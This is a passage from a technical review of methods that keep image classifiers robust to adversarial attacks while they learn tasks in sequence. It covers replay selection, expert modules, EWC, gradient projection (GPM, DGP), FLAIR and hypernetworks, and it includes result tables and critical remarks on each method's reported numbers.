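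The rule for choosing images uses the ten-step PGD attack that training already runs. It counts how many of the ten steps fool the network for each image, and the buffer takes a random sample of the images with a count below five. The rule is meant to leave out unusual images close to the decision boundary. This agrees with what Bai and colleagues found when they stored boundary images, though their best method still trained on such images.

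Mi and colleagues tested both changes with ordinary adversarial training (AT) and with TRADES, using a radius of 8/255 and a 20-step PGD attack. Each table cell gives percent accuracy for plain replay, then for their method. Split Tiny-ImageNet here has ten tasks of 20 classes each.

| Benchmark and stored images | Training | Class-incremental, clean | Class-incremental, PGD | Task-incremental, clean | Task-incremental, PGD |
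|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 200 | AT | 28.18 → 35.68 | 17.86 → 18.40 | 84.49 → 84.87 | 44.30 → 47.30 |
| CIFAR-10, 200 | TRADES | 22.42 → 43.34 | 15.72 → 19.85 | 78.79 → 82.59 | 51.33 → 59.41 |
| CIFAR-10, 5,120 | AT | 61.88 → 64.34 | 27.28 → 31.31 | 91.24 → 91.00 | 56.59 → 60.49 |
| CIFAR-10, 5,120 | TRADES | 20.36 → 39.80 | 16.30 → 23.07 | 88.48 → 86.48 | 64.36 → 69.25 |
| CIFAR-100, 500 | AT | 11.94 → 24.14 | 5.66 → 7.13 | 52.71 → 56.00 | 17.35 → 17.95 |
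| CIFAR-100, 500 | TRADES | 7.59 → 23.24 | 5.43 → 9.93 | 50.75 → 56.68 | 26.89 → 27.39 |
| CIFAR-100, 2,000 | AT | 18.77 → 31.93 | 7.20 → 9.61 | 62.01 → 63.77 | 21.16 → 23.11 |
| CIFAR-100, 2,000 | TRADES | 9.50 → 28.73 | 5.35 → 12.75 | 60.63 → 62.01 | 26.68 → 34.81 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 200 | TRADES | 5.50 → 7.35 | 2.04 → 2.22 | 23.51 → 25.58 | 5.28 → 6.24 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 5,120 | TRADES | 7.24 → 10.95 | 2.39 → 3.01 | 41.36 → 44.81 | 11.01 → 12.92 |

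Robust accuracy rose in every row, but some of the largest gains are over a poor baseline. With 5,120 stored images in the class-incremental setting, the method nearly doubled the clean accuracy of TRADES but still did much worse than plain replay with ordinary adversarial training, both on clean images and under attack. Results also varied a lot between runs, and the 39.80% in that row has a standard deviation of 12 points. On Tiny-ImageNet, no class-incremental network exceeded about 3% accuracy under PGD.

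In the class-incremental setting, scores under AutoAttack were at most 2.4 points lower than under PGD. In the task-incremental setting, they were higher than under PGD in every row, by up to 3.3 points, which is odd because AutoAttack should be the stronger test. This may be because AutoAttack aimed for wrong answers from other tasks, which do not count as mistakes when the model is given the task label.

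A method that alters logits could appear robust because it disrupts gradient-based attacks. Mi and colleagues checked for this with RayS, an attack that uses only the network's predicted labels. With 200 stored images on CIFAR-10, their method classified 17.49% of images correctly under RayS, compared with 7.55% for plain TRADES. They also built the logit correction into AutoAttack, but this made the attack much weaker, and accuracy rose from 18.35% to 41.76%. High accuracy under the modified attack is therefore not much evidence of robustness.

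The selection rule and the logit correction seem to help in different settings. With 200 images and TRADES on CIFAR-10, the selection rule alone raised task-incremental accuracy under PGD from 51.33% to 59.50%, as much as the full method did. Leaving out only the images that fooled the network at all ten steps worked just as well. In the class-incremental setting, the rule alone did not improve robustness, and most of the improvement came from the logit correction.

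### Adding a module for each task

Another way to avoid the conflict between tasks is to give each task its own network and leave that network unchanged after training. Its outputs and gradients on old images then stay exactly the same, and so does its robustness. *Task-Free Continual Learning via Online Discrepancy Distance Learning* (2022) argues more generally that a memory of fixed size eventually lowers performance on all the data seen so far, and that a growing model can avoid this by training only its newest component and freezing the rest.

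*Dynamic Siamese Expansion Framework for Improving Robustness in Online Continual Learning* (Ye, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies a compromise version of this idea to robustness. Most of its model is a vision transformer, a type of image network, pretrained on other data. All tasks share the transformer's lower layers. The top layers have two copies, a static one that stays fixed during each task and a dynamic one that keeps learning.

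For each new task, the framework adds a small "expert", which consists of one fully connected layer, a linear classifier and a small network that decides how much weight to give each copy. If $h$ is the output of the shared layers for an image, the basic prediction of expert $j$ is

$$c_j\Big(g_j\big(\big[\,a_{j,1}\,f_{\text{dyn}}(h),\;a_{j,2}\,f_{\text{stat}}(h)\,\big]\big)\Big),$$

where $f_{\text{dyn}}$ and $f_{\text{stat}}$ are the two copies, $a_{j,1}$ and $a_{j,2}$ are the weights, $g_j$ is the new layer and $c_j$ the classifier. The brackets mean that the two sets of features are placed side by side. The expert also receives features from all earlier experts. Those whose predictions are more informative about the new task's labels get more weight.

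Old experts stay fixed, but the dynamic copy that feeds them keeps changing, so their outputs can still drift. Ye and colleagues add two penalties to limit this. One compares each old expert's output when it uses both copies with its output when it uses the static copy twice. The other compares the distributions of the expert's features in these two cases, on clean and attacked images. After each task, the dynamic weights replace the static ones. This lets the model keep what it has learned, but it also changes the reference that the penalties use, so small changes could add up over a long sequence.

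The framework computes the penalties on images from the current task instead of replaying old ones. An expert for dogs might therefore be penalized for changing its outputs on pictures of ships, which does not directly protect its outputs on attacked pictures of dogs.

Ye and colleagues compared the framework with replay methods that stored 500 images. Some of these methods used adversarial training. Every method trained on each new image only once. The last column gives the best PGD score among the other methods. CUB200 is a collection of bird photographs.

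| Benchmark | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Best other method, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-10 | 90.72% | 79.79% | 90.90% | 7.29% |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 68.17% | 44.79% | 66.52% | 5.27% |
| Split CUB200 | 58.47% | 19.83% | 40.74% | 0.96% |
| Split TinyImageNet | 60.21% | 40.13% | 60.80% | 3.12% |

The AutoAttack scores cannot be right as printed. On CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet they are higher than clean accuracy, which is impossible under a correctly run attack because the attacker can always leave an image unchanged. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was also higher under BIM, a many-step version of FGSM, than under FGSM (87.43% against 82.36%), which suggests a problem with the attacks or with the gradients they used. The PGD scores are more plausible, but the main text does not state the radius, so they are also hard to compare with other results. The framework may well be more robust than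 the replay methods it was compared with, but these numbers do not show by how much.

*Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (Wang, Wang and Qian, 2025) also uses experts, but for a sequence of new attacks instead of new tasks. The system selects and combines defence experts to stay robust to earlier attacks. Other methods try to do this by replaying data or constraining shared weights.

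### Privacy, overfitting and growth

A replay buffer can't be used where old data may not be kept. Chen and colleagues point out that legal or proprietary restrictions often prevent access to old training data, and they give mobile health as an example of a field that needs continual learning. Their method replaces most of the stored data with public images, but it still needs a few real examples per class to search for those images. Public images can raise the same problem. The collection they mainly used, 80 Million Tiny Images, was withdrawn in June 2020, which Mi and colleagues attribute to privacy concerns. Chen and colleagues found that small ImageNet pictures worked nearly as well, with clean accuracy of 72.57% compared with 74.37%. They also suggest filtering out sensitive images or generating artificial ones.

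Overfitting is hardest to avoid when there are many classes. A buffer of 200 images holds about one image per class by the end of Split Tiny-ImageNet, and no selection rule can make one image represent a class well. Results from Mi and colleagues support using a larger buffer to reduce this problem. On class-incremental CIFAR-10, increasing the buffer from 200 to 5,120 images raised the AutoAttack accuracy of plain adversarial training from 16.94% to 26.69%. The method they proposed reached at most 18.35% with 200 images. But a larger buffer also stores more personal data.

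A buffer can stay the same size as tasks arrive, but each class then gets a smaller share. Chen and colleagues object that networks that add parts for each task can become extremely large and may need to be told at test time which task an input belongs to. Ye and colleagues keep the growth small by sharing most of the transformer among the experts. Later training can then change the inputs to old experts, so the framework needs penalties to keep their answers from changing.

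## Constraining the updates of a single network

A method that keeps one network and no old images avoids both the privacy problem of a buffer and the growth from added modules. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) argue that a large network has many weight settings that perform equally well on a task, so a good setting for a new task probably lies close to the one found for the old task. They also object that replay needs more memory with every task. Constraining the weights can protect more than a buffer does, because replay trains only on a sample of old images, while a constraint can limit updates to changes that leave the outputs the same for every image with similar features, stored or not.

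The difficulty is telling which changes are harmless without looking at old images. To keep the network robust, a change must also be harmless on images an attacker has altered.

### Protecting important weights

Kirkpatrick and colleagues' method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), adds a penalty for moving weights that mattered to the old task. When the network learns task B after task A, it minimises

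$$L_{\text{new}}(w)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i-a_i)^2 ,$$

where $L_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on task B, $w_i$ is the current value of weight $i$, $a_i$ is its value after task A, and λ sets how much the old task counts. The importance $F_i$ comes from the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. It is large if small changes to the weight strongly affect the network's predictions on task A. Each weight is in effect on a spring, and the springs are stiffer for important weights.

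Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on handwritten digits with shuffled pixels. With ordinary training, the network forgot the first task as soon as it moved on to the second. Penalizing changes to all weights equally preserved the first task but left the network too little freedom to learn the second. With EWC, it learned both. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a paper with the same title as Kirkpatrick's, repeated the comparison on shuffled and rotated digits. They also found much less forgetting with EWC, though the network learned new tasks slightly less well.

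None of this protects robustness. In the two-weight classifier, the old input is $(1,0)$, so changing the second weight doesn't affect the old prediction. EWC therefore assigns that weight zero importance and lets it move from 0 to 3 without penalty. Computing the importance on attacked inputs such as $(0.7,-0.3)$ would give the second weight some protection, but standard EWC uses clean inputs.

### Removing the directions that old inputs use

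Other methods constrain the direction of an update instead of individual weights. GEM, from *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017), stores examples from each old task and computes the gradient of the loss on each task's examples. If the next update would raise any of these losses, GEM replaces it with the closest update that would not. Methods that store no old data are often compared with GEM.

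Gradient projection memory (GPM) needs no old images. Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, start from a property of linear layers. If a layer multiplies its input $h$ by a weight matrix $W$, the gradient of the loss for one example is

$$\nabla_W L = e\,h^T ,$$

where $e$ is the error signal from the next layer. Every row of this matrix is a multiple of $h$, so the inputs to a layer determine the directions in which training moves its weights. Old outputs stay fixed if an update $\Delta W$ satisfies $\Delta W\,h=0$ for the old inputs to every layer.

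After each task, GPM runs a sample of the training images through the network and collects the inputs to each layer as the columns of a matrix $R$. Singular value decomposition finds a set of perpendicular directions $u_1,u_2,\dots$ and a singular value for each, which measures how large the inputs' components are along that direction. GPM keeps the smallest number of directions whose squared singular values add up to at least a chosen share of the total. For example, singular values of 10, 3 and 1 have squares of 100, 9 and 1. The first direction accounts for 91% of the total and the first two for 99%, so a threshold of 95% keeps two directions.

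GPM stores these directions as the columns of a matrix $M$ and discards the images. During the next task, it removes from each gradient $G$ the part that lies along the stored directions:

$$G \leftarrow G - G\,M M^T .$$

When that task ends, GPM takes the task's layer inputs, subtracts the part $M$ already covers, and adds directions to $M$ for the remainder. For convolutional layers, GPM does the same with small image patches instead of whole inputs.

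In the two-weight classifier, GPM would store the direction $(1,0)$. If the second task called for an update of $(2,3)$, the projection would remove $(2,0)$ and leave $(0,3)$, the same update that left the old output intact and destroyed its robustness. GEM would also allow this update, because it does not change the loss on a stored copy of $(1,0)$.

### A second projection for the input gradients

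Double Gradient Projection (DGP), the method of Ru and colleagues, extends GPM to cover the directions an attacker can use. Suppose an attacker changes an old image by $\delta$. This moves the input of a later layer from $h$ to about $h+J\delta$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the layer's input with respect to each pixel. After a weight update $\Delta W$, the layer's output on the attacked image, before the activation function, differs from what it was by about

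$$\Delta W\,(h+J\delta)=\Delta W\,h+\Delta W\,J\,\delta .$$

GPM makes the first term close to zero but does not constrain the second. DGP also requires $\Delta W J=0$, which makes the second term zero for any small change the attacker chooses.

The two conditions depend on each other. In a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, the gradient passing through a layer depends on its weights and on which units are active. Preserving the layer's outputs on an old image keeps the same units active, so preserving $WJ$ then preserves the gradient through them.

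The second condition is too strict for the first layer. Its input is the image itself, so $J$ is the identity matrix and $\Delta W J=0$ allows no weight to change. Ru and colleagues considered freezing the first layer after each task, but this seriously damaged learning on later tasks, so they used separate first layers in all their experiments.

The two-weight classifier has only a first layer, so DGP would keep the weights $(1,0)$ for the first task and train a new pair for the second. This solves the problem, but only by giving each task its own network. In Ru and colleagues' networks for handwritten digits, the first layer connects 784 pixels to 256 units and contains about three quarters of all the weights, so most of the weights in these "single" networks are not shared between tasks. The first layer of their Split CIFAR-100 network, however, has only 1,536 weights.

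### Computing the second set of directions

To find the directions for the second condition, DGP takes a sample of images, sums each image's derivatives over its pixels, and decomposes the resulting matrix, which has one row per image. Decomposing the full matrix of derivatives would be ideal, but Ru and colleagues found it too slow. The full matrix has a row for every pixel of every image, which comes to 235,200 rows for 300 digit images of 784 pixels each.

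The sum is the rate at which a layer's input changes when every pixel brightens by the same amount. An attacker brightens some pixels and darkens others, so the response to an attack can change even if the sum stays fixed.

An update can leave the sum of the weights unchanged and still reduce robustness. For example, a classifier with three inputs and weights $(1,0,0)$ outputs 1 on the old input $(1,0,0)$. After an update of $(0,3,-3)$, the output and the sum of the weights are both still 1, so the update meets both conditions in their weaker form. But the absolute weights now add up to 7, and at ε = 0.3 the robust margin falls from 0.7 to $1-0.3\cdot7=-1.1$. DGP does not apply the rule to the first layer, but the same kind of cancellation can happen in later layers.

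After each new task, Ru and colleagues recomputed the gradients for images from the first task to check how well the shortcut works. These gradients drifted less from their original direction with DGP than with the other methods, so the weaker condition seems to preserve more than it guarantees.

The full procedure differs little from GPM. The network trains on a task with a defence against attack. DGP then finds the directions used by the layer inputs and adds them to a pool $P$ for each layer, followed by the directions from the summed derivatives that the pool does not yet cover. For every later task, the update rule is

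$$G \leftarrow G - G\,P P^T .$$

### Why DGP needs a defence that smooths gradients

DGP keeps the old gradients as they are, so it does not make a network robust. If a small change to an old image strongly affected the output after training, it still will. The defence has to make the gradients small before DGP preserves them.

Ru and colleagues used two defences that do this. Input gradient regularisation (IGR) adds the size of the gradient to the loss:

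$$\min_\theta\; L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\| .$$

The second term penalises networks whose loss changes quickly as the image changes. Adversarial training with FGSM has a similar effect indirectly, because it trains the network to give the right answer at a point some distance from the original image. IGR flattens the loss, while DGP preserves the network's outputs and their gradients. Together, the outputs and their gradients determine the gradient of the loss, so DGP can preserve the flatness that IGR produced.

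Defences that do not rely on small gradients, such as cleaning up the input before classification, would gain little from DGP. DGP also preserves only the gradient at each old image, so it does not directly protect the curvature around the image, which matters more at larger radii.

### How much robustness DGP kept

Ru and colleagues compared DGP with six other methods, all with IGR as the defence. The radius depended on both the attack and the benchmark. For PGD, they list two values, most likely the step size and the radius.

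| Benchmark | AutoAttack | PGD | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted and Rotated MNIST | 20/255 | 40/255 (steps of 2/255) | 25/255 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 2/255 | 4/255 (steps of 1/255) | 4/255 |
| Split miniImageNet | 2/255 | 4/255 (steps of 1/255) | 2/255 |

The next table shows average accuracy after ten tasks, over five runs. The last column shows backward transfer under AutoAttack, converted to percentage points. GEM stored 200 examples per task.

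| Benchmark | Method | Clean | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack | Robust backward transfer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | EWC | 84.9% | 50.0% | 43.1% | 39.4% | −47 |
| | GEM | 96.4% | 72.8% | 75.5% | 12.1% | −73 |
| | GPM | 97.2% | 65.7% | 72.9% | 70.4% | −11 |
| | DGP | 97.6% | 75.8% | 81.2% | 81.6% | −1 |
| Rotated MNIST | EWC | 80.7% | 46.5% | 49.5% | 45.1% | −42 |
| | GEM | 96.7% | 74.4% | 76.5% | 11.9% | −73 |
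| | GPM | 97.1% | 65.9% | 71.5% | 68.8% | −10 |
| | DGP | 98.1% | 78.6% | 82.6% | 81.6% | +2 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | EWC | 30.5% | 56.8% | 23.2% | 12.6% | −43 |
| | GEM | 47.7% | 60.6% | 19.4% | 21.2% | −33 |
| | GPM | 53.7% | 58.2% | 36.6% | 34.4% | −13 |
| | DGP | 48.0% | 67.2% | 39.2% | 36.6% | −12 |

On both digit sequences, DGP lost almost no robustness and scored 11 to 13 points higher than GPM under AutoAttack. This is good evidence that the second projection helps, since the two methods differ in little else. GPM kept far more robustness than EWC, so holding the outputs fixed also helps a lot in practice, even though it doesn't guarantee robustness to attacks.

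The results on Split CIFAR-100 are much less impressive. DGP scored only 2.2 points higher than GPM under AutoAttack and 5.7 points lower on clean images, and it lost about as much robustness over the sequence. However, DGP kept 76% of its clean accuracy under attack, while GPM kept 64%.

EWC did badly on every benchmark, and on several it scored close to training with no protection. Ru and colleagues suggest that EWC and IGR interfere with each other because each adds a penalty to the loss, and the penalties pull the weights in different directions. They did not test this explanation separately.

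On Split CIFAR-100, every method scored higher under FGSM than on clean images, DGP by 19 points. The attack was not working properly, so those scores are weak evidence of robustness. On Permuted MNIST, DGP scored higher under PGD at 40/255 than under FGSM at 25/255, although PGD had more steps and a larger radius. Ru and colleagues do not list the number of steps. If PGD took ten steps of 2/255, it could move a pixel by only 20/255 and never reached its full radius.

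For Split miniImageNet, Ru and colleagues give curves instead of final numbers. DGP stayed ahead, but most of the other methods soon fell to near-chance accuracy, so the benchmark is a weak test of DGP against a good alternative. They replaced IGR with adversarial training only on Permuted MNIST, where they compared DGP with GEM and GPM. DGP's lead was larger than with IGR.

### What DGP stores and the room it uses up

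DGP stores only the pool of directions for each shared layer and the separate layers for each task, not images. The pool for a layer with 256 inputs can hold at most 256 perpendicular directions. Storing all of them takes 65,536 numbers, as many as there are weights in a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs.

The more serious limit is that later tasks can't use any direction in the pool, and DGP stores two sets of directions per task where GPM stores one. If the pool fills up, the projection removes the entire gradient and the layer stops learning.

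Ru and colleagues think this explains DGP's lower clean accuracy on Split CIFAR-100, but it is probably only part of the explanation. Based on final accuracy and backward transfer, clean accuracy on tasks just learned was about 60% for DGP and 63% for GPM. Poorer learning therefore accounts for about half of the 5.7-point gap. The rest is due to forgetting, which the extra directions should have reduced.

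When a pool is full, DGP decomposes it again and drops the directions with the smallest singular values. But perpendicular directions of equal length all have the same singular value, so these values don't indicate which directions matter most to old tasks. With the threshold used on the digit sequences, 0.996, this step would free only one direction out of 256. The digit networks can still learn new tasks through their separate first layers, which DGP does not constrain. This may be why they did well after ten tasks, so the results don't show how DGP would do on a long sequence with a larger shared part.

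### Matching the previous network's response to an attack

FLAIR, the method of Cho and colleagues, limits changes to the network's outputs instead of projecting its updates. It works without the task number. While training on a new task, it keeps a frozen copy of the network from the end of the previous task, $f_{t-1}$, and minimises

$$\begin{aligned}
&\mathrm{BCE}\big(f_t^{\text{new}}(x_{\text{adv}}),\,y\big)
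+\alpha\,\mathrm{BCE}\big(f_t^{\text{old}}(x_{\text{adv}}),\,f_{t-1}(x_{\text{adv}})\big)\\
&\quad+\beta\,D\big(\Delta f_t,\,\Delta f_{t-1}\big),
\qquad \Delta f=f(x_{\text{adv}})-f(x).
\end{aligned}$$

BCE is binary cross-entropy, which scores each class separately, and $D$ measures the difference between two outputs. The first term uses only the outputs for the new classes, so training on an attacked image of a ship does not directly lower the score for aeroplanes. Ordinary adversarial training does lower that score directly, which speeds up forgetting. The second term keeps the outputs for old classes close to those of the frozen copy on the same attacked image.

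The third term compares how much each network's output changes under attack. That change depends on the gradient and the Hessian, so matching it partly preserves both without computing them. In the two-weight classifier, if an attacker moves a new input from $(0,1)$ to $(-0.3,0.7)$, the score falls by 0.3 with the old weights $(1,0)$ and by 1.2 with the new weights $(1,3)$, so the term would penalise the move to the new weights. This example is unusually favourable because a linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere. In a real network, the response to an attack can stay the same on pictures of ships but change on pictures of dogs.

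Stored examples are optional for FLAIR. Cho and colleagues tested it with no old images and with a buffer of 2,000, so its results should be read with the buffer size in mind. The table gives accuracy after the last task, at a radius of 8/255. The last column gives the best AutoAttack score among the other methods tested in the same setting. FLAIR+ adds more varied distortions of the training images, and SVHN is the house-number dataset.

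| Benchmark | Stored images | FLAIR, clean | FLAIR, AutoAttack | FLAIR+, AutoAttack | Best other method, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-10 | None | 43.64% | 17.02% | 20.46% | 16.32% |
| Split CIFAR-100 | None | 28.72% | 8.59% | 10.20% | 6.54% |
| Split SVHN | None | 65.16% | 15.96% | 27.21% | 9.10% |
| Split CIFAR-10 | 2,000 | 63.81% | 27.65% | 30.06% | 27.10% |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 2,000 | 38.66% | 13.45% | 14.43% | 8.68% |
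| Split SVHN | 2,000 | 80.83% | 29.77% | 40.10% | 26.68% |

On Split CIFAR-10 with no stored images, FLAIR scores less than a point higher than methods that had forgotten almost everything but the last task. Repeated runs of FLAIR differed by up to 0.6 points, so the lead is small. A network that classified the last of the five tasks perfectly and got everything else wrong would score 20%. FLAIR spreads its robustness over more of the tasks and keeps more of it, but it starts with less. Estimated from the final scores, its accuracy under PGD on tasks just learned averaged about 36%, compared with 74% for adversarial training alone.

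The terms for old classes have overlapping effects. Accuracy under PGD on this benchmark was 11.07% without the second and third terms. Adding only the second raised it to 16.60%, adding only the third raised it to 17.57%, and adding both raised it to 18.42%.

Stored images still raised the AutoAttack accuracy of FLAIR+ by about 10 points on Split CIFAR-10 and 13 on Split SVHN, which is evidence against relying on constraints alone when old data is available. Cho and colleagues also used the same buffer to try to reproduce TABA, which trains on blends of old and new images. Bai and colleagues had not released TABA's code, so the reproduction may differ from the original. It reached 24.18% under AutoAttack with almost no blending and 18.45% with equal blending, which adds to the doubt about whether the blended images help.

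### New attacks on the same task

Some research on continual defence studies a different problem, in which the images and classes stay the same and only the attacks arrive in sequence. A network might train against PGD, then against FGSM, and lose some of its resistance to PGD. The defender still has the original training images, or attacked versions of them, so "no replay" is a much weaker restriction than it is for a sequence of tasks.

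*Defense without Forgetting* (Zhou and Hua, 2024) proposes Anisotropic & Isotropic Replay (AIR), which makes substitutes for old data from the current task's attacked images. It adds noise and random distortions to some images and blends others in pairs, then trains the new network to match the previous network's outputs on these substitutes. Another loss term keeps the new network's outputs similar for an attacked image from the current task and its distorted version.

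On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Zhou and Hua trained a network against PGD and then FGSM. Ordinary adversarial training ended with 17.14% accuracy under PGD, EWC with 24.44% and AIR with 43.00%. Training on both attacks together gave 42.56%. A simpler method that preserves the old features reached 42.51%. AIR's advantage over that method on this sequence was mostly in accuracy under FGSM, where it reached 52.26% compared with 44.54%. Zhou and Hua did not test with AutoAttack.

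The choice of attacks also makes this sequence a little artificial. FGSM and PGD at the same radius search the same box around each image, and a network that resists the worst change in the box resists both, so a defender could keep training against PGD. The problem is more realistic if new attacks change the image in other ways, such as by altering a few pixels a lot instead of all of them a little.

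*Continual Adversarial Defense* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2023) includes attacks of this kind. Its system uses a separate defence model alongside the original classifier. For each new attack, the system receives only ten labelled examples per class. It adds a new set of outputs for that attack and stores one average feature vector per class, which helps it retain its defence against the attack without keeping the images. A small third network sets how much weight the defence model and the original classifier each get on each input.

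On CIFAR-10, average accuracy over the attacks seen so far fell from 94.5% after the first attack to 78.2% after eight more varied attacks, while EWC ended at 22.2%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the system kept 88.1% accuracy on clean images, close to the undefended classifier's 89.8%. These scores are much higher than those in white-box tests because the attacker does not know about the defence. The attacks target the original classifier, and the system learns to recognise the images they produce. An attacker who could compute gradients through the whole system might reduce accuracy much further.

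*Robustness Under Data Scarcity* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also assumes only a few examples of each new attack, but uses them for adversarial training. The method pushes clean images away from the boundaries between classes and balances training across attacks. Instead of replaying old examples, it generates artificial features from a statistical model of the features it has seen. The paper reports higher clean and robust accuracy than earlier methods on CIFAR-100 and the full ImageNet dataset.

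All three methods protect a network whose classes never change, so their results do not show whether the methods could keep robustness on old classes while learning new ones. Krukowski and colleagues nevertheless compare SHIELD with AIR, among other methods.

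## Generating each task's network with a hypernetwork

Keeping a separate copy of the network for each task would avoid working out which weight changes are harmless to old tasks, but the memory needed would grow with each task. In *Continual learning with hypernetworks*, von Oswald, Henning and colleagues (2019) regenerate the copies instead of storing them. Later papers call their method HNET.

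The method uses two networks. The target network $f$ classifies images, and the hypernetwork $H$, with weights $\Phi$, outputs the target network's weights. For task $t$, the hypernetwork receives a task embedding $e_t$, a short vector of learned numbers, and produces

$$\theta_t = H(e_t;\Phi).$$

An image passes only through the target network, as $f(x;\theta_t)$. During training, the gradient of the classification loss passes back through $\theta_t$ to $\Phi$ and $e_t$, and the optimiser directly updates only these two. In the experiments on ten shuffled-digit tasks, an embedding of 24 numbers was enough to specify a classifier with about two million weights.

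### Remembering weights instead of images

The hypernetwork is itself a network that learns tasks in sequence, so it can forget too. The penalty that prevents this comes from an older idea. If the old images were still available, one could freeze a copy $\theta^*$ of an ordinary network before each new task and penalise any change in its outputs on those images:

$$\sum_{j<t}\;\sum_{x\in D_j}\big\|f(x;\theta^*)-f(x;\theta)\big\|^2 .$$

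This needs every old image. But a hypernetwork's inputs are embeddings and its outputs are weights, so each old task gives it only one input and one output to remember. Putting $H$ in place of $f$ and the old embeddings in place of the old images gives

$$L_{\text{out}}=\frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{j<t}\big\|H(e_j;\Phi^*)-H(e_j;\Phi)\big\|^2 ,$$

where $\Phi^*$ is a copy of the hypernetwork from just before task $t$. The copy can regenerate the old weights whenever the penalty needs them, so the method stores no old images and no old classifiers.

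Using a hypernetwork removes the conflict between tasks in the two-weight classifier from earlier. Let the hypernetwork be a 2 by 2 matrix $\Phi$ that multiplies the embedding, so $H(e;\Phi)=\Phi e$. With $e_1=(1,0)$, the first task's weights are the first column of $\Phi$, which is $(1,0)$ after training. If the second task has $e_2=(0,1)$, training on it changes only the second column. That column can become $(1,3)$ while the first task keeps its weights $(1,0)$ and its robust margin of 0.7.

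Learned embeddings usually overlap. With $e_2=(0.6,0.8)$, a gradient step that moves the second task's weights also moves the first task's weights 60% as far. The penalty discourages this change to the first task's weights, but the optimiser can still learn the new task by relying more on the second column.

Penalizing changes to all weights equally was too restrictive for Kirkpatrick and colleagues' ordinary network. HNET also applies an equal penalty, but only to changes in the weights generated from the old embeddings, so the new task can have completely different weights.

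### One training step

The full method evaluates the penalty slightly ahead of the current weights:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}(\Phi,e_t)+\frac{\beta}{t-1}\sum_{j<t}\big\|H(e_j;\Phi^*)-H(e_j;\Phi+\Delta\Phi)\big\|^2 .$$

Each step on task $t$ works as follows:

1. The hypernetwork generates $\theta_t$ from $e_t$, and the target network classifies a batch of current images. This gives the task loss.
2. The optimiser uses the gradient of the task loss to compute a candidate change $\Delta\Phi$, but does not apply it.
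3. The hypernetwork generates the old tasks' weights with $\Phi+\Delta\Phi$, and the penalty compares them with the weights from $\Phi^*$.
4. The optimiser computes the gradient of the whole loss, treating $\Delta\Phi$ as a constant, and updates $\Phi$. It also updates $e_t$ to lower the task loss.

Training on task $t$ updates $\Phi$ and $e_t$ but leaves the copy $\Phi^*$ and the earlier tasks' embeddings frozen. When the task ends, $e_t$ is frozen too, and a copy of the current $\Phi$ replaces $\Phi^*$.

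The candidate change $\Delta\Phi$ matters most at the start of a task, when $\Phi=\Phi^*$. Without it, the penalty and its gradient would both be zero, so the penalty would not protect the old tasks during the first step. Von Oswald and colleagues found that including $\Delta\Phi$ improved performance only slightly.

The factor β sets how much preserving the old tasks matters relative to learning the new one. Suppose an old task and a new task both depend on a single hypernetwork weight φ, the old task requires φ to stay at 0, and the new task's loss is $(\varphi-3)^2$. The total $(\varphi-3)^2+\beta\varphi^2$ is smallest at $\varphi=3/(1+\beta)$. With β = 0.01, φ moves to 2.97 and the old task is almost unprotected, while with β = 9 it moves only to 0.3 and the network learns little of the new task. A real hypernetwork has many weights and can often satisfy both tasks, so the exact choice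 of β matters less. On 100 shuffled-digit tasks, final accuracy was similar over a wide range of β. Very low values caused forgetting, and very high ones reduced accuracy on new tasks because training time stayed the same.

### Generating the weights in chunks

A hypernetwork that outputs all of a classifier's weights at once needs a very large last layer. ResNet-32, an image classifier used as one of the target networks in the original experiments, has 468,540 weights. Producing them from 32 numbers with a single linear layer would take about 15 million connections.

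Chunking avoids this by using a small hypernetwork repeatedly. Each call produces one piece of the target network, and a second input, the chunk embedding $c_i$, determines which piece:

$$\theta_t=\big[\,H(e_t,c_1;\Phi),\;H(e_t,c_2;\Phi),\;\dots,\;H(e_t,c_N;\Phi)\,\big].$$

For ResNet-32, each call to the hypernetwork generates 7,000 weights, so generating the whole network takes 67 calls. All tasks share the same chunk embeddings, and the hypernetwork is slightly smaller than the classifier it generates.

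The saving restricts which classifiers the hypernetwork can produce. The hypernetwork for ResNet-32 had no hidden layer, so its output was apparently the sum of a part that depends on the task and a part that depends on the chunk. If so, any two tasks' networks differ by the same 7,000 numbers in every chunk. Hidden layers remove this restriction, but *Scalable and Efficient Continual Learning from Demonstration* (2023) notes that a small chunked hypernetwork can be less expressive and remember fewer tasks than a regular one.

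Shared chunk embeddings can also cause forgetting, because changing one changes part of every old network. *An Unlearning Framework for Continual Learning* (2025) freezes them after the first task. It generates the larger classifiers ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 in about 200 chunks, with separate output layers for different types of parameter.

### Clean accuracy over long sequences

The original experiments measured only clean accuracy. The table gives average accuracy with the task number known, both just after the network learned each task and at the end of the sequence. The last row covers a sequence that starts with all of CIFAR-10 and continues with five groups of ten classes from CIFAR-100.

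| Benchmark | Tasks | Just after learning | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | 5 | 99.79% | 99.79% |
| Permuted MNIST | 10 | 97.58% | 97.57% |
| Permuted MNIST | 100 | 96.12% | 96.18% |
| Permuted MNIST | 250 | 95.54% | 94.19% |
| CIFAR-10/100, shallow network | 6 | 74.75% | 71.29% |

In 2019, von Oswald and colleagues trained a hypernetwork on 100 tasks in sequence with no loss of accuracy. For the 250-task sequence, they computed the penalty on at most 32 randomly chosen old tasks per step instead of all of them, and accuracy fell by just over one percentage point.

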